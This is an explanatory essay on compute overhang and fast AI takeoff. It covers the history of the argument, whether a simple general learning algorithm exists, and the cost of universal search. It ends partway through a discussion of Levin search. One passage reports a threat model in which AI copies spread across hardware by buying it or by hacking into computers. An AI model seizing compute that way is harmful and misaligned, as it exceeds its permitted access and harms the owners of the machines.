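# Compute overhang: could a simple general learning algorithm quickly exploit ordinary idle hardware?

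## What a compute overhang is, and the argument built on it

A compute overhang is a surplus of computing hardware beyond what a new artificial intelligence (AI) algorithm needs when researchers discover it. It is also called a hardware overhang or a computing overhang. Software is easy to copy, so if researchers learned how to build a human-level AI when the world already had enough computers to run a million of them, a million could be at work soon afterwards, without any new chip factories. Since at least 2010, writers on the future of AI have used this possibility to argue that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, might be very short.

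A more specific version of the argument concerns a universal learning algorithm, a single procedure that can learn any of a very wide range of tasks without being redesigned for each. If such an algorithm exists, is simple, has so far escaped notice and needs little computing power, whoever found it could run it on commodity hardware, the ordinary computers and graphics cards that anyone can buy or rent. AI capability would then jump soon after the discovery. Whether this could happen depends on separate claims about algorithms, computing requirements and hardware.

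### Training compute, running compute and efficiency

"Compute" means computing work, or the capacity to do it. The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in the format that scientific programs use. FLOP measures the total work a machine does, and FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures how fast it does that work.

An AI system that learns uses compute in two ways. Its training compute is the total FLOP its makers use once to train it, and its running compute is the FLOP/s each copy then needs to operate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) imagined large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits inside a robot, working through large sets of training data. The manufacturer would then copy the result into many robots with modest processors. Earlier, in *The time scale of artificial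 intelligence*, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1985) observed that training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal but training the next costs very little, because the contents of memory can be copied quickly from machine to machine.

In an example with invented numbers, a company owns 10,000 GPUs (graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once and that developers use to train and run AI). Each sustains 10^14 FLOP/s, so together they deliver 10^18 FLOP/s. A system with a training compute of 10^24 FLOP occupies all of them for 10^24 / 10^18 = 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days. If one trained copy has a running compute of 10^14 FLOP/s, it fills one GPU, so the company can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends.

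Now someone finds an algorithm that needs only a hundredth of the compute to train and run a system with the same performance. Algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance, has risen by two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). The company can train the system in under three hours and run a million copies. Perhaps more important, an outsider with only 100 GPUs can train it in the original twelve days.

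An algorithm could reduce the compute needed for training without reducing the compute needed to run the trained system, or the reverse. If training took a lot of compute but running took little, a rich organisation would have the first system, and copies could then spread to ordinary machines. If training took little compute but each copy needed a whole data centre to run, there would be few copies, no matter who had the algorithm. Calling a future algorithm "cheap" is therefore not very informative without specifying whether it is training or running that takes little compute.

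### Rival meanings of the term

Researchers do not agree on what "compute overhang" means, and people who use it without a definition often talk past each other.

*Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page from AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, defines an overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software. If the owners turned that hardware over to AI, many more powerful systems would soon follow the first. AI Impacts contrasts this with the case where the software comes before the hardware has become cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

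The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that has long discussed AI risk, defines a computing overhang as a situation in which new algorithms exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. An artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broadly human abilities) might then run on a small fraction of the easily available hardware. The wiki's example comes from a 2010 report by a council of science advisers to the US president. Between 1988 and 2003, solving a benchmark model for production planning became about 43 million times faster. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000.

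That example shows that algorithms can improve faster than chips, but it doesn't illustrate an overhang well. A factor of 43,000 over fifteen years is slightly more than a doubling each year, so users had time to absorb each improvement before the next arrived. An overhang in the strong sense requires the efficiency gain to arrive all at once, or at least much faster than people can find new work for the machines it frees. The benchmark also covers only one kind of planning problem, so a large gain on it is weak evidence about general intelligence.

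"Overhang" can also mean the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A developer that has spent a hundred million dollars on its largest run and could raise ten billion by next year has a large overhang in this sense. This is useful for forecasting the next generation of models, but it measures how far existing methods can go with more money, rather than how much a new method could do with existing hardware. If a new algorithm needed only a hundred GPUs, the size of the largest possible run would be nearly irrelevant.

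Some people use "overhang" even more loosely, to mean only that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. This claim means almost nothing on its own, because a good enough algorithm might need very little hardware and a bad enough one would fail with any amount. Any claim about a surplus therefore has to specify, or at least put bounds on, the algorithm that would use it.

The argument about a late and simple learning algorithm combines the AI Impacts meaning with the LessWrong one. A jump in efficiency lowers the amount of hardware each system needs, and the existing stock of machines determines how many such systems the world can run. This is why the report defines a compute overhang as the surplus of available hardware over what a new algorithm needs when someone finds it. In the worked example, the company already had a surplus before the better algorithm, because the machines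 that trained the first system could run 10,000 copies of it, and the better algorithm multiplied that surplus by a hundred.

### From the "hardware argument" to the overhang

Later authors trace the idea of an overhang to Moravec and Solomonoff, although the word appears in neither man's essay. The two men argued that falling hardware prices were a reason to expect human-level AI at all.

In a purer version of the argument, Moravec held that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as AI researchers' computers. He used this to explain the field's slow first decades. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but the power behind a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) because research groups multiplied and bought ever cheaper computers. After 1990 the figure doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs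 that read print, recognised speech and drove vehicles followed. He estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, based on a comparison with the retina, and expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s. He also thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

In this account software keeps pace with hardware, and Moravec compared the result to water slowly flooding a landscape. But his dates allow for a surplus of computing power that he did not discuss. He expected the largest supercomputers of about 2008 to be more than powerful enough to match a human mind, but he expected their owners to use them for physics and other problems. If a human-level program appeared only when a $1,000 machine could run it, much larger computers would already be installed, each able to run it many times over.

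Solomonoff fits the label less well. He thought the most critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which would cover how a machine learns, devises and tests new concepts, and stores information. He thought the theory might take from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. After that he allowed five or ten years for machines that could improve themselves and read English, and a few more for a machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields. This is an early form of the hope for one general method. He also estimated that the cost of hardware halved every four years, so hardware would get cheaper while theorists worked.

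What he left out was the stock of idle machines. His model of the period after human-level AI has the world buying its artificial scientists year by year. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *R* the rate of spending. Then:

dc/dt = R·x  
d(ln x)/dt = A·c

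In the first equation, the number of artificial scientists grows in proportion to spending and to what a dollar buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of scientists working on it, with *A* chosen so that a community of constant size would double *x* every four years. Each quantity speeds the other's growth, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. That time is 4.62 years when *R* = 1, which at starting prices buys the equivalent of the whole human community in a year, and 11.11 years when *R* = 0.1. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, but he still thought growth of at least a hundredfold very likely within the eleven years.

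So an explosive increase does not need an overhang. In these equations, an overhang would change the starting point, because *c* would jump on the first day to the number of artificial scientists the spare machines could run, and the feedback would begin from there.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg (2010) set out the older reasoning in numbered steps in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. ("Singularity" here means a runaway growth in machine intelligence, also known as an intelligence explosion.) They wrote that Moravec, Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge had all presented versions of the argument. It holds that processing power beyond that of the human brain will become inexpensive within several decades, that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. In *Why early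 singularities are softer*, a blog post about their talk, Sandberg (2010) called this the "hardware argument" and pointed out that critics usually attack the step from cheap hardware to software, since people can have fast machines without knowing how to program a mind.

Sandberg took that objection to the hardware argument seriously and made it a premise of a different argument. If AI is hardware-limited, meaning that compute is the last missing ingredient, the first human-level system will need most of the capacity of the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little for copies. If AI is software-limited, meaning that the right algorithm is the last missing ingredient, hardware will keep improving beyond what is needed while researchers look for the algorithm. When they find it, there will be spare computing capacity, or a "hardware overhang". Shulman and Sandberg inferred that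 a late discovery would therefore bring a sharper takeoff than an early one.

The idea soon entered the literature on AI risk. Salamon and Bostrom, in *The Intelligence Explosion*, an abstract for a planned book chapter, cited Shulman and Sandberg for the claim that if software is the bottleneck for AI, hardware able to run it at far more than human speed might already exist when it arrives. They added that digital minds would multiply to fill the available hardware, either through purchase, until one more AI would earn less than its computing cost, or through other means such as hacking. The chapter was published as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), *Intelligence Explosion*, and is the reference LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives for the term.

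Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) give a full definition in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, a short article for a philosophy magazine. They suppose that computing power keeps doubling according to Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips, while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult" to work out. When the software does arrive, there could be "tremendous amounts of cheap computing power available" to run it. Copies would spread across the hardware and soon outnumber people, and they might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. Muehlhauser and Bostrom forecast neither the doubling nor the difficulty, and they do not claim that the missing algorithm is simple or that training it would take little computing power.

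Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, from the same year, gave the idea its widest audience and put it inside a more general account of takeoff. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary written for an online reading group, reduces that account to a ratio:

growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. A hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance because, for a time, adding machines is enough to improve the system. Bostrom grouped it with a content overhang, a store of existing text and data that a new AI could absorb quickly. The reading group was not persuaded by this part, and one reply in *Superintelligence 6* objected that both overhangs had probably been used up already and that each could help only once. A hardware overhang ends when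 all the spare machines are in use. After that, growth depends on how quickly software improves or new hardware is added.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put together with the idea of a universal learning algorithm, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A simple general learning algorithm exists.
2. It needs little compute to train and to run.
3. That much hardware is available many times over, and people can put it to use.
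4. Someone finds the algorithm only after hardware has become plentiful.
5. More hardware gives more capability.

Therefore AI capability jumps soon after the discovery.

Premises 2 and 3 determine the size of the overhang, which is the compute people can obtain divided by the compute the algorithm needs. If either number is off by a factor of 100, so is the result. Premise 4 explains why this ratio is already large on the day of discovery, instead of growing slowly afterwards where everyone could see it. Premise 5 is that the extra machines would make the algorithm more capable.

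Muehlhauser and Bostrom's argument doesn't need premise 1, because a complicated program that took a century to write would also have surplus hardware to run on. Simplicity matters for the more alarming version because a simple algorithm wouldn't need a large organisation to build it and could appear with little warning. Generality matters because a method that worked in only one field would raise capability only in that field, and researchers would have to find another method for the next.

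Premise 3 depends as much on being able to put hardware to use as on the hardware being available, because machines have owners, and most owners bought them for a reason. Salamon and Bostrom named two ways to get access, purchase and hacking. Purchase can go only as fast as contracts and budgets allow, and it stops when a copy no longer earns enough to cover its cost. Hacking doesn't have these limits, but it assumes an AI that is already skilled at breaking into computers and inclined to do so.

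Premise 4 is in tension with the first two. If the algorithm is simple and takes little compute to test, and suitable machines have been available for years, it is odd that nobody has found it. Sandberg's view of research offers a partial answer. Algorithmic inventions are rare and depend on one another in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten. Even an idea that is short once written down can depend on many earlier ones. However, *Superintelligence 27*, a later summary from the same reading group, notes that more hardware lets builders rely less on understanding and more on brute force. Abundant compute then enlarges the potential surplus but also shortens the time in which it builds up. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that any AI that showed promise would probably already be running near the limit of available hardware,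 because researchers have no reason to leave that hardware unused. This objection is strong when progress is visible and gradual, but weaker against an algorithm that nobody had thought of, since nobody could have been scaling it.

For premise 5, Sandberg lists three ways extra hardware could raise an AI's effective intelligence. It could make the system faster, give it greater intellectual power, or run more copies of it. These are not equally useful. His remark about the 10,000 researchers also applies to copies, and if research really is a chain of steps that each depend on the last, a million copies may finish only a little sooner than a thousand. Solomonoff argued the reverse in an afterthought to his essay. He expected that multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* would multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*, because the parts of one large machine share all their information,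 while human scientists are limited by having to communicate through speech. Neither man had measurements of AI systems to settle the question, and they were partly discussing different things, since Sandberg's point was about many separate workers and Solomonoff's was about a single larger mind.

The main counterargument is that finding a good solution among an enormous number of candidates takes a lot of computation, and so does finding the heuristics (rules that guide the search towards promising options without a guarantee of being right) that make it manageable. A simple algorithm that starts with almost no knowledge would have to do all of that searching itself, which could take more computation than any existing hardware can provide. This challenges premise 2 directly, especially the claim that training takes little computation. It therefore also challenges premise 3, because hardware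 with a thousand times the capacity an efficient algorithm needs may still be inadequate for a more demanding one. A stronger form of the objection also challenges premise 5: if problems become steeply harder as they grow, each further gain in ability takes many times the hardware of the last. *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects this stronger form, arguing that it ignores constant factors and additional resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate return. Neither form refutes premise 1, since an algorithm can be general and short enough to write on a page but still need too much computation to be practical.

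## Does a simple general learning algorithm exist?

Premise 1 is true in a purely mathematical sense, because theorists have defined learners that could master any computable task with unlimited computation. The overhang argument needs a learner that runs on real machines. The best reason to think one exists is the human brain, which is physically small and can learn chess, chemistry and carpentry.

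### The case from the cortex

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies neuroscience for what it implies about AI safety, makes a detailed argument based on the brain. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots, which learn mostly by predicting human text) don't have it.

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, consists of some 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers that have different types of neurons and patterns of connection. Byrnes thinks the whole sheet runs one more or less uniform learning algorithm, which starts from random settings. On this view, the areas for vision and language run the same algorithm and differ mainly in the signals they receive.

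For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, he argues that the brain's design must still be simple enough to fit in the genome. The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long, and each letter is one of four, which makes roughly 6 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even at one bit per synapse, a full list of them would be some 16,000 times larger than the genome. The genome therefore can't hold a complete wiring diagram, but it can hold rules for growing a brain and adjusting its connections afterwards. Since little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, the rules that made the difference were probably a modest addition.

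The range of things people learn also suggests a general learning algorithm. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets with the same brain design, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. A person learning to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, with no change to the brain's design. Byrnes also points to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without having been exposed to a grammatical language. He expects that an LLM trained on data with no grammatical language would never produce any.

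Finally, nobody knows how the cortex does this. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers compute. A correct and complete theory could become a program that sees, reasons and runs companies, but existing simulations are very limited. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists but nobody has discovered it yet.

The breadth of human learning is the strongest part of this argument. The language example is weaker than it looks. In 2017, Mordatch and Abbeel had simple neural networks cooperate in a simulated world, and the networks developed a shared code of symbols that they could combine to express new meanings. The code was far from a human language, but the networks had no linguistic examples to start from.

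The genome argument also shows only that the brain's starting design is simple compared with an adult brain's wiring, which is a very low standard. At 775 megabytes, the genome would be an enormous program by human programmers' standards. Much of it describes the rest of the body, so the brain's share is smaller, but even one megabyte has room for dozens of separate mechanisms. A compact set of growth rules could also produce an intricate brain whose abilities are mostly inborn rather than learned, just as a short program can draw an intricate pattern.

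### One learner or many mechanisms

Many evolutionary psychologists believe that the mind is a large collection of specialised programs, a view known as evolved modularity that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby began to popularise around 1990. On this view, natural selection shaped each program for a recurring problem, such as recognising faces, finding food, choosing a mate or watching for predators. If this is right, copying the brain's method would mean copying many separate programs, and premise 1 would lose its best example.

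*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Jacob Cannell, 2015) defends the opposite view. Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a prior (an initial preference for some models of the world over others), a utility function that scores outcomes, and a learning algorithm that keeps rewriting the machine's internal program based on experience. An infant machine would contain a little code for the learning machinery and almost nothing else. In humans, Cannell allows for a rough initial layout, a fairly complicated reward system and a small library of inborn circuits, and he thinks people learn the rest.

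He relies mainly on experiments in which part of the brain takes on a job it doesn't normally do. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. The auditory cortex developed edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, although less well than with a normal visual cortex. In 2011 Thaler and colleagues scanned blind people who navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, and found that they processed the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. Other researchers have fed signals to the tongues of blind users, who learned a primitive kind of sight from them.

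The first critic to reply to Cannell listed three facts that a theory of general learning has to explain. Specialised brain regions sit in mostly the same places in different people, and even in different species. Damage to one region can cause a narrow and lasting disability such as face blindness. Many mammals can do complicated things straight after birth. The critic suggested that any general learning system in the brain is an inefficient backup for when a specialised mechanism fails.

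Cannell answered that damage to a region would destroy learned skills stored there as well as inborn ones, so face blindness doesn't favor either theory. On newborn animals, he argued that species with small brains and short lives gain less from learning and so depend more on inborn circuits outside the cortex. When experimenters removed the cortex, rabbits kept much more of their ability to move than large primates did, with cats and dogs in between. He didn't directly explain why regions sit in the same places, but his theory can accommodate it. If the nerves from the eye always arrive at the same patch of cortex, that patch will always learn to process vision.

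The rewiring results are good evidence that the cortex does not depend on elaborate inborn circuits for each sense. They are much weaker evidence about language or planning, since no experiment has swapped those between regions in the same way. Cannell suspected that crude surgery caused the ferrets' poorer sight, but auditory cortex might equally have some inborn bias towards sound.

The modular view also had followers in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later became one of the best-known proponents of a fast takeoff, built on Cosmides and Tooby in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). On the first page, he rejected the idea behind premise 1. He wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". He noted that anatomists divide the cortex of each hemisphere into 52 areas by differences in cell structure, which fits poorly with the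 idea that the cortex is a uniform sheet. He also compared the mind's subsystems to the heart. An animal without a heart is dead, however good its other organs are, and a mind might likewise need all of its main parts before it works at all.

Yudkowsky called the search for one underlying process "physics envy" and blamed it for much of AI's record of overpromising. In his account, researchers would seize on a single property of the mind, such as logic or parallel processing, declare it the key to intelligence, and move on to another when it failed. He granted that neural networks can be trained on many kinds of problems, but thought being applicable to many problems one at a time was different from general intelligence.

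His paper also gives a reason not to infer that the human brain's design is simple from the fact that all humans share it. Suppose an eye needs five parts, and the gene for each occurs independently in a fifth of the population. Only one individual in 3,125 (5 to the power of 5) would have a working eye, so selection could hardly favour any of the genes. Machinery with many interdependent parts therefore has to be nearly universal within a species. We would expect billions of people to share a brain design whether it was simple or very complex, so Byrnes's argument has to rest on how much that design can learn.

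### Objections from neuroscience and machine learning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Byrnes that even a short algorithm can take a very long time to find. A thirty-page guide could convey much of what makes a modern LLM work, he wrote, yet the field needed many years of research to learn it. The size of the genome limits how long a description of the brain's algorithm can be, but not how much work it takes to discover the algorithm.

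Byrnes mostly agrees. He compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody has proved despite a million-dollar prize. He notes that many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took enormous effort to find. Researchers were also confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework.

His critics doubt that the missing piece is a single insight. One argued that natural selection keeps only small changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many innovations that were each useful on their own. There might be twenty of them. The genome certainly has room for that many, and the six layers of the cortex look complex enough for at least six. If so, researchers could find a few, build a moderately capable system, and then spend years on the rest.

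Another commenter replied that researchers may not find the pieces in the order in which evolution added them. Someone who copies a modern steam engine part by part may see nothing move until the last part is in place, even though engineers developed the engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked. A rat's brain may also already contain every important idea, and evolution may have spent the time between rats and humans on problems such as supplying a larger brain with blood. Both explanations are possible, but neither comes with evidence that it is true. The argument from evolution does not prove that there are many separate innovations either, since one of them could account for most of the benefit.

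People also disagree about the parts of the brain beneath the cortex. A commenter who had built models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, thought that the cortex and the transformer (the neural network design behind almost all LLMs) do roughly the same job, which is to build a large predictive model of the world. On this view, LLMs lack any equivalent of the deeper structures, and a human-level AI would be an LLM with extra components attached. Cannell also gives the basal ganglia a central role, likening them to a computer's central processor. In his account, they learn to route information between general-purpose regions of cortex.

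Byrnes acknowledges that the cortex works with the thalamus, the basal ganglia and other structures. But he thinks the undiscovered principles are in the cortex, and that AI researchers already know the useful principles behind the rest, including feedback loops and learning from errors in predicted reward. Research on conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, suggests that the division is less clear. Lesion studies show that the simplest form of eyeblink conditioning depends on the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When there is a gap between the signal and the puff of air that makes the animal blink, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its frontal cortex. Fear conditioning depends on the amygdala. The brain therefore has several learning systems, and a copy of the cortex alone might not do very much.

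The cortex may have no undiscovered algorithm left to find. One critic of Byrnes quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Biological neurons are so unlike artificial ones that researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm in living tissue. The critic also suspected that people who know every ugly detail of the standard LLM recipe are biased towards expecting the real answer to be more elegant, even though the recipe is already very simple.

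This critic also pointed to alternatives to the transformer such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which handle sequences quite differently but perform about as well, with none clearly better. The critic inferred that most progress probably comes from scale and that there may be no much better algorithm to discover. Another commenter replied that all these designs might share the same flaw. That is hard to rule out, because developers train them all in much the same way, by adjusting connection strengths to predict the next piece of text. Comparing them can show that the choice of network matters little under this learning method, but not how well a different method would do. Byrnes adds that the choice of network has mattered at least once, since an older design, the LSTM, improves with compute along a visibly different curve from the transformer.

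We partly have to wait and see whether LLMs already contain the core. Byrnes believes they will never scale to superintelligence, but says he won't argue for that view. His example of what they couldn't do was to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Since he wrote that in June 2025, LLMs have taken on much longer programming and research tasks, so fewer tasks now seem to require a new algorithm.

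Byrnes says neuroscientists have spent decades and billions of dollars looking for the brain's core algorithm without finding it, and he takes this as a sign that something important remains undiscovered. One of his critics argues that if so many specialists have failed, there may be no such algorithm, and that even if LLMs stall there is no reason to expect a breakthrough within ten years. Byrnes concedes that valuable inventions rarely stay available for years before anyone notices them. His counterexamples include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, but neither had thousands of specialists looking for it. The Riemann Hypothesis is a fairer comparison because many specialists have tried to prove it, but it doesn't settle the matter, since a long-open conjecture may have a short proof, a very long one, or none.

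### Architecture or knowledge

Even if a simple general learner exists, it might owe most of its ability to what it has learned. This was a central question in the debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, which took place on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and is collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. By then Yudkowsky expected AI to go from modest to overwhelming ability within weeks or even hours, mostly because an AI could redesign its own thinking. His 2002 paper had already listed self-improvement among the advantages of artificial minds while denying that intelligence has a simple essence, so he had not needed premise 1 to take self-improvement seriously.

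Hanson put the disagreement in terms of "architecture", meaning the general design of a mind as opposed to its contents. He asked how powerful the undiscovered insights into architecture are. If a few big ones remain, a team that found one could get far ahead of everyone else, but if most of the value lies in thousands of small improvements and a vast store of knowledge, no single discovery will give a team that kind of lead.

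Yudkowsky and Hanson both cited the work of Douglas Lenat. In the 1980s Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could modify its own heuristics, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. But EURISKO stopped making progress, and Lenat decided that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. He began Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand, one statement at a time, until the system knew enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson argued that anyone who admired EURISKO should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

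Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no knowledge. As a test, he proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random label. He argued that the chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but Cyc would be left with little more than some logic and counting, because its links to the real world existed only in the minds of the people reading the words. He wrote that without the brain's hidden algorithms, a store of facts is "only a tape recorder playing back human words". Hanson answered that the test was a poor measure of knowledge, because a person couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word they heard or spoke with a random label.

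The other disputed case was chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours in overall layout. According to Yudkowsky, human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet humans dominate the planet and no chimpanzee can be a scientist. A fairly small change in brain design seems to have had a very large effect. He also argued that general intelligence must have some common cause, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

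Hanson attributed human dominance to culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned much more precisely, and free hands gave them more uses for it. Culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it to build on, so a small difference between two ape species could determine whose culture began to grow quickly. He thought the correlation between mental tests might have mundane causes, such as brain chemistry or clever people marrying each other. He knew of little reason to think that people with high IQs have some component that others lack.

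If Hanson is right about chimpanzees, the brain can be an example of a general learning algorithm and still offer little support for a sudden jump. People with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history. Their learning algorithm didn't produce science until many generations had accumulated knowledge. A newly invented AI would have a much easier start because it could read what people have already written, the content overhang Bostrom described. That reading would still take compute.

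Hanson had other reasons to doubt big architectural insights. Economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small advances. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones. He also said that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply an old method on a larger scale. He compared a theory that would suddenly allow much better minds to one that would suddenly allow much better cities. Nobody believes in such a theory of cities, because a city works well when its people get countless details right.

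Developments since the debate have supported parts of each position. Systems that converse and write code were not built from hand-entered facts, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected. But LLMs came from applying a general training method, most of it decades old, to a huge quantity of human writing, rather than from a deep new theory of the mind. So knowledge mattered about as much as Hanson and Lenat thought, though the machines learned it instead of having people type it in. In 2015 a critic told Cannell that deep learning needed a different architecture for each task. That claim now looks weaker, because developers use transformers for text, images and sound with fairly small changes.

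Cannell sided with Hanson on this point, although he believed in a universal learning algorithm more firmly than almost anyone. He reasoned that if the algorithm is simple and general, differences in ability must come mainly from training data and computing power. He still thought human-level AI might appear suddenly, but he expected it around when engineers could build and train networks with roughly the brain's computing power. On his view, a simple algorithm makes hardware more important and a late discovery that needs hardly any hardware less likely.

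### The Bitter Lesson and the search for a successor

The history of AI offers a good deal of support for simple, general methods. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first but later held them back, and more general methods overtook theirs by using more computation. This happened in chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and later in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computation grows. He thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

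Sutton's examples are good evidence for a weak form of premise 1, that a few general procedures can learn a great many things, but they give little support to the overhang argument, because in every case the simple method won by using more compute. He gives no example of a simple method that was overlooked for years and then beat its rivals on a fraction of their hardware. The brain remains the only real candidate, and only if it turns out to need little compute.

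Several prominent researchers now want something better than LLMs, but they disagree about what is missing. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton said that LLMs imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. He was unsure whether they count as an example of his lesson, since they absorb so much human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a new company, has continued to argue in 2026 that LLMs alone won't reach human-level intelligence. The design he has promoted since 2022 has six separate modules rather than a single algorithm. One handles perception, another predicts what will happen next, and another scores how bad an outcome would be.

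Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, comes closest to Byrnes's view. He told Patel in November 2025 that current models generalise far worse than people do. He said evolution might explain why humans learn to see and move so easily, but reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for that, so people probably have a better way of learning in general. He said he had ideas about what it is but declined to describe them. He expected a system that learns as well as a human in 5 to 20 years, while Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 for his new paradigm. Sutskever also pointed out that important ideas in AI have not needed the largest computers of their day. AlexNet, the image recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs, and the first transformers used no more than 64. That was enough to show that the ideas worked, but developers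 have since used many orders of magnitude more compute to develop the transformer into today's LLMs.

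## What theory says about the cost of universal search

Since the 1970s theorists have known a procedure, only a few lines long, that can solve an enormous range of problems without problem-specific instructions. It is far too slow for anything difficult, and the reason it is slow is the main theoretical argument against premise 2, the claim that a simple general algorithm would need little compute.

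### Simplicity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record can print it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, notes that changing the programming language alters the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits. The difference is limited because a program can always begin with an interpreter for another language. The main drawback of Kolmogorov complexity is that no algorithm can compute it. An algorithm can find shorter and shorter programs for a string, but in general it can't determine whether it has found the shortest.

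Ray Solomonoff used program length to define an ideal form of learning in 1964, two decades before his essay on when AI would arrive. Imagine giving a computer a program written by coin flips, one bit per flip. The probability that its output begins with a particular string *x* is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), added up over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*

where *l(p)* is the length of *p* in bits. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand attempts and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million, so the shortest programs contribute most to the sum. To predict the next bit of some data, a learner compares *M* for the data followed by a 1 with *M* for the data followed by a 0. This method, Solomonoff induction, keeps every explanation that fits the data but gives the short ones more weight.

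Solomonoff induction learns quickly from data. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) give a proof, adapted from Hutter's work, that for any source a program could imitate, the expected squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the true ones add up to at most about 0.69 times the source's complexity in bits, even over an endless sequence. But calculating *M* exactly would require knowing what every possible program will print, which no algorithm can work out. Solomonoff induction therefore satisfies premise 1 in theory but fails premise 2, because no finite amount of compute is enough to run it.

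### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that a real machine can run. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, even if they are hard to find, such as factoring a large number.

Suppose one of two programs will solve a problem quickly, but nobody knows which. Hutter points out that a machine can run both at half speed and stop as soon as either finds the answer, which takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. Levin search extends this trick to every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal shares of the machine's time. Instead, a program of *l* bits gets a share of about 2^(−l). Whenever a program produces an answer, the machine checks it, and carries on if the answer is wrong. If some program of *l* bits solves the problem, then

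total time ≤ 2^l × (that program's running time + the time to check its answer)

The limit holds for every program that solves the problem, so a longer program can give a lower limit than a shorter one if it is fast enough to make up for its length.

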